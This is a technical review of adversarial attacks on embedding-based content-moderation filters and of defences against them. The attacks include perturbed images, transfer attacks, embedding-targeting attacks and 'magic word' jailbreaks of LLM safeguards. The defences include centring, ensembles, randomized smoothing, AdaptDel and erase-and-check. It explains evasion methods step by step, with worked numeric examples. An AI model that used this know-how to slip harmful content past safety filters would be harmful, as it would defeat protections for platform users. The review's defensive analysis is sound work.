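Hardened encoders still give some protection against changes larger than those used in training. Croce and colleagues trained their encoders at 4/255 but ran the unsafe-image test at 8/255, so the 75.0% is for changes twice as large as those in training. Schlarmann and colleagues tested even larger changes in images designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA answered 13 of 40 requests without an attack, 16 under an attack at 32/255 and 23 at 64/255. With ordinary CLIP, it answered 12, 28 and 36. They caution that a better attack might do more damage. Changes of 64/255 are plainly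 visible, but an attacker may not care as long as viewers can still make out the picture.

Hardening also helps against some attacks that can change a few pixels a lot. Croce and colleagues tested this by limiting the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel value. Under this attack, the FARE encoder's accuracy on NIGHTS was 66.1%, compared with 0% for ordinary CLIP.

Crops, rotations and mirroring move an image's content instead of adding noise to it. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change a value at the edge of a dark object against a bright wall from 0.1 to 0.9, a difference of 204/255. The picture looks the same to a person, but the change is far above the limit on pixel changes, and neither TeCoA nor FARE trains on such shifts. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image transformations break modern AI-based content moderation. An operator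 can embed several crops of each image and use the highest score, but every extra crop requires another pass through the encoder and adds another chance of a false alarm.

Croce and colleagues' tests gave the attacker an advantage by altering the 224-by-224 image that the encoder receives. A real platform usually shrinks and compresses an upload first, which can blur away some of the changes, although an attacker who knows the process can allow for it. In one example from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), two commercial detectors stopped flagging an explicit image after a perturbation attack. This shows that such attacks can work outside the laboratory, though one image is little evidence of how often they do.

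The unsafe-image test also favoured the defender by assuming that the attacker didn't know which images the filter had stored. Croce and colleagues didn't report how the hardened filter performs against an attacker who does. In their closest test, on NIGHTS, they trained small heads on frozen encoders using only ordinary images, then attacked each encoder and head together at 4/255. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 0.0% with ordinary CLIP and from 92.5% to 78.2% with the FARE encoder. A head can therefore inherit much of its encoder's robustness without adversarial training, even when the attacker knows both the encoder and the head.

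However, choosing between two images is an easy task. In zero-shot classification, where the attacker also knows everything, the same FARE encoder's average accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 60.2% to 28.4% at 4/255. Many of those datasets have dozens of classes or more, so an image's embedding doesn't have to move far to reach the wrong one. A content filter has only two or three classes and should do better, but its 75.0% was measured against an attacker with incomplete knowledge. LAION's detector went from 28.2% to zero once the attacker had the head.

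## Attacks that transfer without access to the classifier

An attacker who has a filter's encoder can often evade the filter without seeing its classifier head. LAION's detector missed most attacked images under these conditions. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of access to cut a classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to below 8%. When the attacker has to guess which encoder the filter uses, success rates range from almost zero to almost 100%.

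### The argument step by step

An attacker can concentrate on changing the embedding and ignore the head if three things are true: the encoder is public, so the attacker can compute any input's embedding; the head is too simple to undo a change in the embedding; and a large enough change in the embedding alters most heads' decisions.

Many filters use a public encoder. If the classifier on top is logistic regression with weight vector w, shifting the embedding by Δ changes the logit by exactly w·Δ, whatever the original embedding.

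Whether a large shift in a message's embedding evades the filter depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. In the toy filter with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the harmful message at (0.8, 0.6) has a logit of 2.8. A shift of length 1 directly against w lowers the logit to −2.2, and the filter passes the message. A shift of the same length along w raises the logit to 7.8, and one parallel to the boundary leaves it at 2.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and most directions are nearly parallel to the boundary. With 384 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with w. A random shift would therefore have to be about 20 times as long as the message's distance from the boundary to cross it, and half of all random shifts raise the logit instead.

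Attackers can avoid this problem by aiming for the embedding of a specific harmless input instead of choosing how far to move. If an altered harmful image has exactly the same embedding as a harmless one, every head gives both the same score, and a near match is often enough. For example, a harmless message at (0.1, 0.2) has a logit of −0.9 and a margin of 0.18, so the toy filter passes anything whose embedding lies within 0.18 of it. The attacker doesn't know that margin, but can pick an input that any sensible filter would pass comfortably. The argument also applies to complicated heads. However, the attack requires fine control over the embedding, which attackers have with images but mostly lack with text.

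### Two early experiments

In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) froze a network trained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer to sort CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Their attacker knew the frozen network but not the new layer, the classes or how many there were. The attacker instead used the network's original final layer, which sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and altered each picture until that layer put it in a different class. Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%.

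Random noise of the same size raised the error rate to 44.38%, so only about half of the increase came from the attack's choice of direction. Noise usually does much less damage, and the classifier may have been unusually fragile because the researchers had enlarged the small pictures to fit the network. They call the network ResNet50 in one sentence and ResNet18 in the next, so it is unclear whether the attacker had the same encoder as the target.

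Another of their experiments gives cleaner evidence that the head matters little. They trained several networks of one design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, prepared attacks on one and tried them on another. At 8/255, attacks that used the first network's head cut the other's accuracy to 11.01%. Attacks that ignored the head and used only distances to the average embedding of each class cut it to 10.57%, and both results are close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attacker still needed labelled pictures from the target's classes to compute those averages.

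Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, froze VGG Face, a public face-recognition network, and trained a new final layer to recognise five people. The attacker had VGG Face but no photographs of the five, and tried to craft an image that the system would classify as one of them with at least 99% confidence. Of the crafted images, 87.82% succeeded, compared with 12.60% of random faces.

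Each crafted image made one of the 4,096 embedding coordinates very large and kept the rest near zero. If that coordinate has a weight of 0.05 for one person and 0.03 for another, a value of 20 puts the first person's logit ahead by 0.4, which gives that person a 60% probability over the other. A value of 1,000 puts it ahead by 20, and the probability is practically 100%. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because almost any difference between them is enough to decide the result when the coordinate is that large.

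To block the attack, Rezaei and Liu added a class for unknown faces, but 78.24% of the crafted images still got through. The lowest rate they reached with such a class was 41.40%, with the system's ordinary accuracy down to 87.72%. Checking the size of the coordinates worked better. The largest value they saw for a normal face was 47.22, and images crafted to peak at 50 almost never succeeded.

Many content filters already have a stronger version of this check, because they scale every embedding to length 1, which prevents any coordinate from exceeding 1. The attack was also easier than evading a content filter, because Rezaei and Liu set no limit on how much the picture could change and the attacker had no harmful content to preserve.

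### Tests on current encoders

Pulfer and colleagues tested DINOv2, a newer image encoder that many developers use unmodified. They trained one head to name the objects in a picture and another for segmentation, which means labeling each pixel with the object it belongs to. Their attack used only the encoder. It changed pixel values, typically by about 1% of the brightness range, to turn the embedding as far as possible from its original direction. For comparison, they ran attacks with full knowledge of one head.

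| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Encoder only, on the summary token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Encoder only, on the tokens for image patches | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Full knowledge of the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Full knowledge of the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2% |

The better encoder-only attack damaged classification and segmentation at once, and did almost as much damage to each as an attack designed for that task. The attack on the segmentation head, by contrast, left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy. The same encoder-only method cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports a different attack on CLIP and similar encoders that disrupts classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth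 estimation.

These results show that when a platform uses one encoder's embedding for several classifier heads, one altered upload may evade all of them.

A content filter might still catch some attacks that reduce accuracy to near zero in a test with many classes. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker in such a test, but evading a filter requires making it classify harmful content as harmless. An embedding pushed away from its original position could still land on the harmful side.

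In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to add faint noise to any picture so that its embedding matched that of one chosen picture. This comes closer to evading a content filter, where the attacker would choose a harmless picture to match. With CLIP as the encoder, an unseen classifier head gave the altered picture the chosen picture's label 96% of the time on average, with a range of 68% to 100% depending on which datasets the attacker and the head used.

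### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

Inputs that fool a surrogate are more likely to fool the target if both models are vulnerable to shifts in similar directions. For linear classifiers, if the attacker shifts an embedding by a distance d directly against the surrogate's weights, the target's logit falls by d × c × ‖w‖, where c is the cosine between the two models' weight vectors and ‖w‖ is the norm of the target's.

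Suppose the toy filter has weights (3, 4) and the attacker's surrogate has weights (4, 3). The cosine between them is 24/25 = 0.96, so crossing the real boundary along the surrogate's direction takes a shift of 0.58 instead of 0.56. With surrogate weights (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the shift has to be 0.93. With (4, −3), the cosine is zero, and no shift in that direction crosses the boundary. For two different encoders, the same calculation applies to the directions in which pixel changes move each model's score.

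Models trained on similar data tend to be weak in similar directions because training reinforces any feature that helps with that data, including faint patterns that people ignore. Abdelkader and colleagues found that attacks prepared on one CIFAR-10 network cut the accuracy of two networks with different designs to 24% and 26%. The attacks did more damage to a network of the same design, but they would have done far less to these two if the networks' weaknesses were unrelated.

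Lei and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. Their published success rates average 61% to 83%, depending on the surrogate, but these averages include each surrogate's success against itself. Excluding those cases, the averages are 56% to 81%. Success rates for individual pairs of encoders ranged from 4% to almost 100%.

Pulfer and colleagues found much less transfer among 18 encoders, although nearly all had learned from ImageNet, so shared training data is not enough to make attacks transfer reliably. Attacks carried over only occasionally and with no clear pattern, though somewhat more often between different sizes of the same model family. The encoders that Lei and colleagues used also shared a design. Lei and colleagues generated their noise with a network trained on many pictures, so it may have exploited weaknesses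 less specific to one encoder, whereas Pulfer and colleagues fitted each altered picture to a single encoder.

Transfer attacks on text have recently become much more effective. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five text classifiers of different designs, treated one as the unknown target and used the other four as surrogates. The attack replaced words with synonyms and had ten attempts at each text. The table shows how often it changed BERT's classification, compared with the better of two older transfer methods on each dataset.

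| Dataset | Best older method | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 22.4% | 58.8% |
| MR film reviews | 38.0% | 70.2% |
| Yelp business reviews | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 37.4% | 99.1% |

The attack also worked on two commercial sentiment services without knowledge of their models, which is evidence that keeping a model secret doesn't stop attacks on text. In tests on 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba's service and 75.3% against Google's.

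The figures probably overstate the danger to a content filter. They include every changed verdict, including those where the synonym swaps also changed the text's meaning, which they often do. The longer reviews also give an attacker more words to swap than a short harmful request would. All five classifiers were complete models trained for sentiment or news topics, not small heads on frozen encoders, so the rate for an embedding-based content filter could be higher or lower.

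### Hiding, changing and combining encoders

An operator could train a private encoder so that attackers have no exact copy of it. The results of Pulfer and colleagues suggest that this would stop many attacks on images, but it would also give up much of the cost advantage of these filters. A commercial encoder available only over the internet is a partial substitute, because its weights stay secret. But an attacker can usually buy access to the same encoder and measure how far each edit moves the embedding.

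Fine-tuning a public encoder is easier, but studies disagree on whether it stops transferred attacks. Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks made on public encoders against fine-tuned versions. Accuracy on the altered images was 92.4% when they had retrained all of DINOv2's weights, but 10.4% when they had used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains small additions and leaves the original weights unchanged. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of six encoders, but their attacks still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on average.

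The most likely explanation is that the encoders changed by different amounts. Pulfer and colleagues retrained on ImageNet, which has over a million images. Lei and colleagues used STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, and report that the encoders' weights barely changed. An operator with a few thousand labelled jailbreaks is closer to the STL-10 case and shouldn't rely on fine-tuning as a defence unless tests show that old attacks no longer work.

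An operator can also have several different encoders vote. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combined two public encoders with one that the operator trains privately, and tested the combination on pictures of ten kinds of animal. Robust accuracy was 35.46% with a single public encoder. Having all three encoders vote raised it to 59.40%, and adversarially training the two public ones raised it to 74.71%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also improved, from 85.01% to 91.66%. Adding more encoders did not reliably help.

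In related tests, robust accuracy on the animal pictures averaged 88.5% when the attacker knew one of the public encoders and 86.8% when the attacker knew both. The small drop is encouraging, but the attacker never had access to the private encoder. An attacker who could prepare inputs against all three encoders together would probably lower accuracy further.

Robust accuracy also depends on the voting rule. On CIFAR-10, averaging the heads' outputs gave 75.8%, giving more weight to confident heads gave 77.7%, and weighting heads by entropy, another measure of certainty, gave only 25.8%.

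Suppose a filter uses three encoders, and an attack always fools one of them and fools each of the others 30% of the time, independently. A majority vote then misses the attack 51% of the time, because the attacker needs to fool only one more encoder. Flagging anything that at least one encoder flags reduces the miss rate to 9%, but produces most of the three encoders' combined total of false alarms. Either way, the operator must run three encoders on every message.

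Limits on queries stop attackers who learn by trial and error. In Rezaei and Liu's comparison, an attack using the target's outputs needed over a million queries to reach a 76% success rate. Their own crafted images needed only one query each, because they were prepared entirely on the public network. SEP-Attack's ten tries would also fit within most limits. If those tries were independent, its 58.8% success rate on AG-News would correspond to about 8.5% per try. The real rate per try is probably higher, since the candidates resemble one another. Even so, blocking an account after one or two flagged messages should prevent some attacks.

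### Embeddings crowded around a mean

Many text encoders produce embeddings that, when scaled to length 1, cluster around an average embedding instead of spreading evenly in all directions. An operator can reduce this weakness without hiding or retraining anything. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of different Wikipedia texts. The average was 0.71 for sentence-t5-base, 0.69 for e5-base-v2 and 0.36 for nomic-embed-text-v1, whereas an even spread would give an average near 0. Pulfer and colleagues noticed the same kind of imbalance in some image encoders.

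The average similarity is roughly the square of m's length, so m has a length of about 0.84 for sentence-t5-base. Nearly every embedding contains this large common part. The remainder, which distinguishes one text from another, has a typical length of only about 0.54.

The part that all embeddings share hardly varies in the training data, so a head learns little about how to treat changes in it. Text that does change it can move the embedding into a region with no training examples, and the same change can affect many different messages. Liang and colleagues found that added text reduced three kinds of head on frozen embeddings to near-chance performance, that some of this text also worked against other encoders, and that centring the embeddings restored much of the lost performance.

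Centring replaces each embedding e with

(e − m)/‖e − m‖.

The formula subtracts the average and scales the remainder to length 1. Before this step, a harmful message at (0.96, 0.28) and a harmless one at (0.96, −0.28) have a cosine similarity of 0.84. The average is m = (0.96, 0), so subtracting it and rescaling moves the two messages to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Suppose a head flags any message whose second coordinate is at least 0.15, and an attacker moves the harmful message to about (0.995, 0.10). The head misses it. After centring, the altered message is at about (0.33, 0.94), so a head that flags second coordinates above 0.5 catches it.

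The rescaling causes the change here, because subtracting m alone would leave the second coordinate at 0.10. Subtracting m also doesn't let logistic regression learn anything new, because w·(e − m) + b is the same as w·e plus a different constant, which the head could have learned anyway. Standardisation subtracts the average and divides each coordinate by its usual spread. A linear head can absorb the subtraction into its constant and the division into its weights, which probably explains why Liang and colleagues got little protection from standardisation.

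Centring requires the operator to retrain the head on the centred embeddings, but it adds little other work. Liang and colleagues found that about 100 texts are enough to estimate the direction of m accurately, and that all three heads ranked unaltered text better after centring. It is less certain how well centring works against an attacker who expects it, because the tests reused text chosen to work on uncentred embeddings. Anyone with the public encoder can also estimate m and prepare an attack on the centred version.

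## What can be proved about an embedding-based classifier

One line of arithmetic can prove that a small classifier head makes the same decision throughout a region of embedding space. It is much harder to prove anything about the texts an attacker might submit. Existing proofs for text cover only a limited number of added or changed words, and none covers a paraphrase. Most also require thousands of encoder calls per message.

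The robust accuracies in the previous sections are only upper bounds. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's decision cannot change within a stated set of inputs or embeddings, so it gives a lower bound. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that refuting the two kinds of claim requires different evidence. One counterexample inside the stated set refutes a certificate. A reported robust accuracy of 75% already allows for failures on a quarter of attacked inputs, so one more failure doesn't refute it.

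### A box around harmful embeddings

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to certify the head. They embed a collection of harmful texts, draw a box around the embeddings and check whether the head flags every point in the box. The box has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate. With a logistic regression head, the lowest logit anywhere in the box is

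z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Each coordinate adds its own term to the logit, so the logit is lowest at the point where each coordinate is at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. The score rises with the logit, so if the score at this point is above the threshold, the head flags every point in the box. The result is exact, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

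Suppose a head has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and a box runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. The logit is lowest at the corner (0.6, 0.5), where it is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the score is 0.55, so at a threshold of 0.5 the head flags everything in the box. If the box extends to 0.8 in the second coordinate, the lowest logit is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, at (0.6, 0.8), and the proof fails.

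A proof can fail even if the head doesn't miss any text. Suppose the larger box comes from just two harmful texts, at (0.6, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.8). Their logits are 0.6 and 0.7, so the head flags both. The failing corner is 0.4 away from the nearer text, and there may be no text there.

Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to follow the directions in which the embeddings spread most. The logits stay the same as long as the weights rotate too. In the example, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two texts, where the lowest logit is 0.6, and the proof succeeds. In a second version, a clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups, and each group gets its own box.

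### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues trained and tested three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the boxes around 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen, a public dataset. Every box failed, both at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms and at a lower one that caught all 100 harmful texts in a test set.

The single boxes were certain to fail, because a box cannot pass if it contains a text that the head already misses. Texts used to build them scored as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, below even the lower thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. The clustered boxes were likely to fail for the same reason, although clustering can leave unusual texts outside every box.

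Kezins and colleagues take the missed texts as evidence that the failures are real rather than just a product of the boxes' shape. That seems fair, since the two examples they print are strings of sexist and anti-Chinese remarks. But anyone could have found these misses by running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts.

This kind of proof adds little for a linear head. The lowest logit in the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest region without dents that contains them, is always at one of the points. A linear head therefore flags the whole region exactly when it flags every text. A box around the points covers the same region plus the space out to its corners, which may contain no texts.

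The boxes would also have left out many new harmful texts. When Kezins and colleagues built them from 9,900 texts and tested them on 100 others, Llama's single box contained only 23% of the new harmful texts, while GPT-2's contained 83%.

They also tried a probabilistic version, in which they fitted one or more Gaussian distributions to the harmful embeddings and calculated what share of the fitted distribution each head would flag. A linear head turns a Gaussian distribution of embeddings into a Gaussian distribution of logits. If the logits have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the threshold is at logit t, the flagged share is 1 − Φ((t − μ)/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With several Gaussians, the flagged share is the weighted average of the shares for each one.

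The table compares these shares with the classifiers' results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier and threshold | Fitted distribution flagged | Harmful texts caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| Llama, both thresholds | 80% | 100% | 3% |
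| BERT, lower | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, lower | 98% | 100% | 83% |

BERT caught 86% of real harmful texts but only 55% of the fitted distribution, and Llama showed a similar gap, so the fitted distributions seem to describe the embeddings poorly. GPT-2 had the best coverage at the balanced threshold but also flagged a quarter of harmless texts. Even an accurate fit would give only the chance of catching a randomly drawn harmful embedding, not one that an attacker chose.

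Kezins and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 and used LoRA for Llama, so none of the three encoders was frozen. The box calculation works for any logistic regression head, but it doesn't cover the encoder. They acknowledge this limit and add that nobody can turn a failing point in the box back into a text.

### Randomised smoothing

The box formula doesn't work for a random forest or a neural network head. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee that holds for any classifier if the operator replaces its single decision with a vote. The method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer.

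Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate (not the sigmoid function from the first section), and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. With two classes, the vote cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 97.7% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, so the certified radius is about 2σ.

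In the proof, the worst classifier for the defender, given only p, has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. With this boundary, a shift of length d lowers the winning label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

A linear head's decision boundary is a hyperplane, which is the worst case that the randomized smoothing certificate assumes, so the certified radius equals the margin. The harmful message in the toy filter has a margin of 0.56. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy stays on the harmful side with probability Φ(0.56/0.5) = Φ(1.12) ≈ 0.869, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.12 = 0.56. Dividing the logit by the length of w gives the same radius without sampling.

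In practice, smoothing gives a slightly smaller radius than the margin, because the operator can only estimate p. If the classifier labels 869 of 1,000 noisy copies as harmful, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.83, which gives a certified radius of about 0.48.

Smoothing is more useful for nonlinear heads, and it can take little compute. If the noise is added to the embedding, the encoder runs once and only the small head processes the noisy copies. The guarantee applies to the vote over those copies, not to the original head, so the operator has to use the vote in production. The head also usually needs training on noisy embeddings, or it may classify the noisy copies badly.

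With images, the noise can be added to the pixels, and the guarantee then covers changes to the picture itself. Each noisy copy needs a full pass through the network. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% for the smallest radius to 44% for the largest.

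For comparison, changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255, the limit in the unsafe-image tests on CLIP, is a shift of length 12.2. The largest radius in these results is a quarter of that. A filter with two classes should do better than a 2019 network with 1,000, but it would need a radius four times as large as the best one here to cover that shift.

### From embeddings to text

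A certified radius in embedding space guarantees nothing about text unless we also know how far an edit can move the embedding. In the earlier tests of CLIP's text encoder, single-character attacks cut the average cosine similarity to 0.56, which is a distance of about 0.94 for embeddings of length 1. A message could have a valid certificate with a radius of 0.56, and one typo could still get it past the filter by moving its embedding outside the certified region.

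Conversely, a proof can fail because of a point that no attacker could reach, since it matches no actual text.

*NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch between regions of embedding space and sentences the "embedding gap". Its method builds each region from a sentence and several versions of it with altered characters, words or overall wording. Such a region is more relevant than a ball of fixed radius because it follows the directions in which real edits move the embedding. But its usefulness depends on the altered versions used to build it, and an attacker's rewording may still fall outside it.

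Closing the gap requires a proven limit on how far each edit to the text can move its embedding. If that limit were 0.1, a margin of 0.56 would guarantee that no five edits could change the classification. Kezins and colleagues say that known methods for transformers give limits too loose to be useful, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) mentions one approach that gives guarantees for convolutional text classifiers, an older design, but says that it is much less accurate and robust than smoothing. The paper also says that smoothing methods that add noise to embeddings typically fail to cover edits of any size.

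### Smoothing by deleting words

Huang and colleagues apply the noise to the text instead. Their method makes thousands of copies of the text, deleting each word with a fixed probability, then classifies each copy and takes a vote. The resulting certificate covers inserted, deleted and replaced words. A misspelling counts as one replaced word, however many letters change.

The method works because an edited text and its original often become identical after the deletions. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and the attacker replaces one word. The deletions remove the altered word from 90% of the copies, and deleting words from the original text would produce those same copies with the same probability. The attacker can therefore affect the classifier's answer on at most 10% of the copies.

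If each word has a 90% chance of being deleted from a copy, the chance that five replaced words all disappear is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the attacker can affect at most 41% of the copies. If 95% of the original's copies were labeled "harmful", at least 54% still are after the attack, and the majority vote doesn't change. A sixth replacement could lower that figure to 48%, so the certificate covers only five replacements. Even if all the original's copies had been labeled "harmful", no more than six replacements could be certified at this deletion rate.

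Raising the deletion rate increases the number of edits that can be certified but leaves the classifier with fewer words to classify. Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still leave enough to classify, so AdaptDel raises the rate with length to keep the expected number of remaining words roughly constant. If it deletes 90% of a 230-word text, it deletes 95% of a 460-word one. A variant called AdaptDel+ tunes the rate separately for different length ranges. Because inserting or deleting a word changes the deletion rate, the proof is more complicated than the example above.

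Huang and colleagues tested both on a RoBERTa language model that they had fine-tuned on shortened texts. The certified edits in the table are averages over the whole test set, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

| Task | Words per text | Accuracy, no smoothing | AdaptDel: accuracy | AdaptDel: certified edits | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
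| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 | 56.2% | 0.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 | 88.1% | 2.8 |
| SpamAssassin e-mails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 | 96.9% | 12.4 |
| LUN unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 | 95.1% | 10.7 |

Spam detection is the closest of these tasks to content filtering, and it has the best result. AdaptDel+ certifies an average of 12 word edits, about 5% of a typical e-mail, and loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Spam probably suits the method because signs of it appear throughout the message, so a few surviving words are often enough to identify it. The guarantee is much weaker for film reviews, whose sentiment may depend on a single sentence.

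Harmful requests to a chatbot can be much shorter than any of these texts. If a request has ten words and the deletion rate is 90%, all ten disappear in 35% of the copies. The classifier has to label an empty text harmless, or it would flag the empty copies of innocent requests too. So it can label at most 65% of the copies harmful, which is enough to certify the result against only one replaced word. A lower deletion rate would leave more words in each copy, but each edit would also affect more copies.

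The vote can help against larger changes than the certificate covers. Huang and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers with TextFooler, the synonym-swapping method, on 200 texts from each of three datasets. On film reviews, the attack cut AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5%, while the accuracy of a model that relied on adversarial training fell from 94.0% to 10.0%. On spam, AdaptDel's accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%. The accuracies under attack are again upper bounds, and each search stopped after 3,000 queries.

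Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A paraphrase can replace every word of a request, which puts it outside any certificate based on edit distance.

### Erase-and-check

A content filter has to resist attacks in only one direction, because attackers want harmful prompts to look harmless and hardly anyone wants the reverse. An older method, erase-and-check, relies on this. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, and they describe it as the first framework with provable guarantees against adversarial prompts.

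Suppose a filter flags a harmful prompt of 12 tokens, and an attacker adds 15 meaningless tokens at the end to change the verdict. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20 removed tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. The version with 15 tokens removed is the original prompt, which the filter flags, so erase-and-check flags the altered prompt no matter which tokens the attacker added.

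The method is therefore certain to catch at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter catches with no attack. Used as the filter, Llama 2 caught 92% of plainly worded harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and a fine-tuned DistilBERT caught 100% of the 120 it was tested on. The guarantee doesn't depend on the filter's design, so it would also hold for an embedding-based classifier.

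Checking many versions of each prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the pass rates may be lower for prompts from real users. For example, if someone asks "How do I avoid poisoning my dog?", a version of the method that can erase tokens from the middle would also check the question without the word "avoid", which could trigger a false alarm.

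Attackers can insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, not just at the end, and the method then has to try every position. If they scatter tokens throughout, it has to try every combination. For a 20-token text, erasing up to 20 tokens from the end means checking at most 21 versions, but erasing any combination of up to six means checking 60,460. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with nothing erased to 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six.

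### Certificates for text and images together

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a filter that judges a picture and its caption together. It shows that separate certificates for the picture and the caption don't guarantee the joint decision, because an attacker can stay within each limit and still change that decision. Its method adds Gaussian noise to the picture, randomly replaces some tokens in the caption and calculates a single guarantee for both.

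Delattre and colleagues tested the joint certificate on LlavaGuard, a guard model, with 400 memes whose text and picture each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. They averaged the results over the roughly 100 memes for which at least one method could certify something, so the averages for all 400 would be lower. The joint certificate covered about three tokens added at the end of the text. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere, it covered an average of 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for a certificate for the text alone. They explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, and in those cases a different verdict may be correct.

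Even these small guarantees rely on the smoothed filter flagging a meme whenever the probability that a noisy copy looks unsafe is above 0.0046%, or about 1 in 22,000. If LlavaGuard wrongly flags one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless meme, the smoothed filter should flag that meme too. An operator would have to check the false-alarm rate before using such a low threshold.

### What a guarantee costs

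Most guarantees that apply to actual inputs require processing each message more than once, which removes the main advantage of an embedding-based classifier.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Model calls per input |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of a linear head | Shifts of the embedding | 1 |
| Gaussian noise on the embedding | Shifts of the embedding | 1, plus thousands of calls to the head |
| Erase-and-check, end of prompt | Up to 20 added tokens | 21 |
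| Erase-and-check, scattered | Up to 6 added tokens in a 20-token text | 60,460 |
| AdaptDel | Word edits | 5,000 |
| Delattre and colleagues | Token and pixel changes | 10,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues, images | Pixel changes | About 100,000 |

Certifying a text with AdaptDel or AdaptDel+ takes roughly 2 to 4 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor. A service with a million messages a day would need 23 to 46 of these processors running around the clock. Chat messages are often shorter than the test texts, though, and would take less time. Delattre and colleagues need about 500 seconds to certify one meme on a faster processor, mostly because LlavaGuard is a much larger model.

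An operator can avoid some of this computation by calculating certificates only on a test set and using fewer copies for live traffic. Cohen and colleagues needed only 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds to classify an image without certifying it. But with so few copies, the vote was too close to call for 12% of images. A filter has to flag or pass such inputs, and attackers can aim for a close vote.

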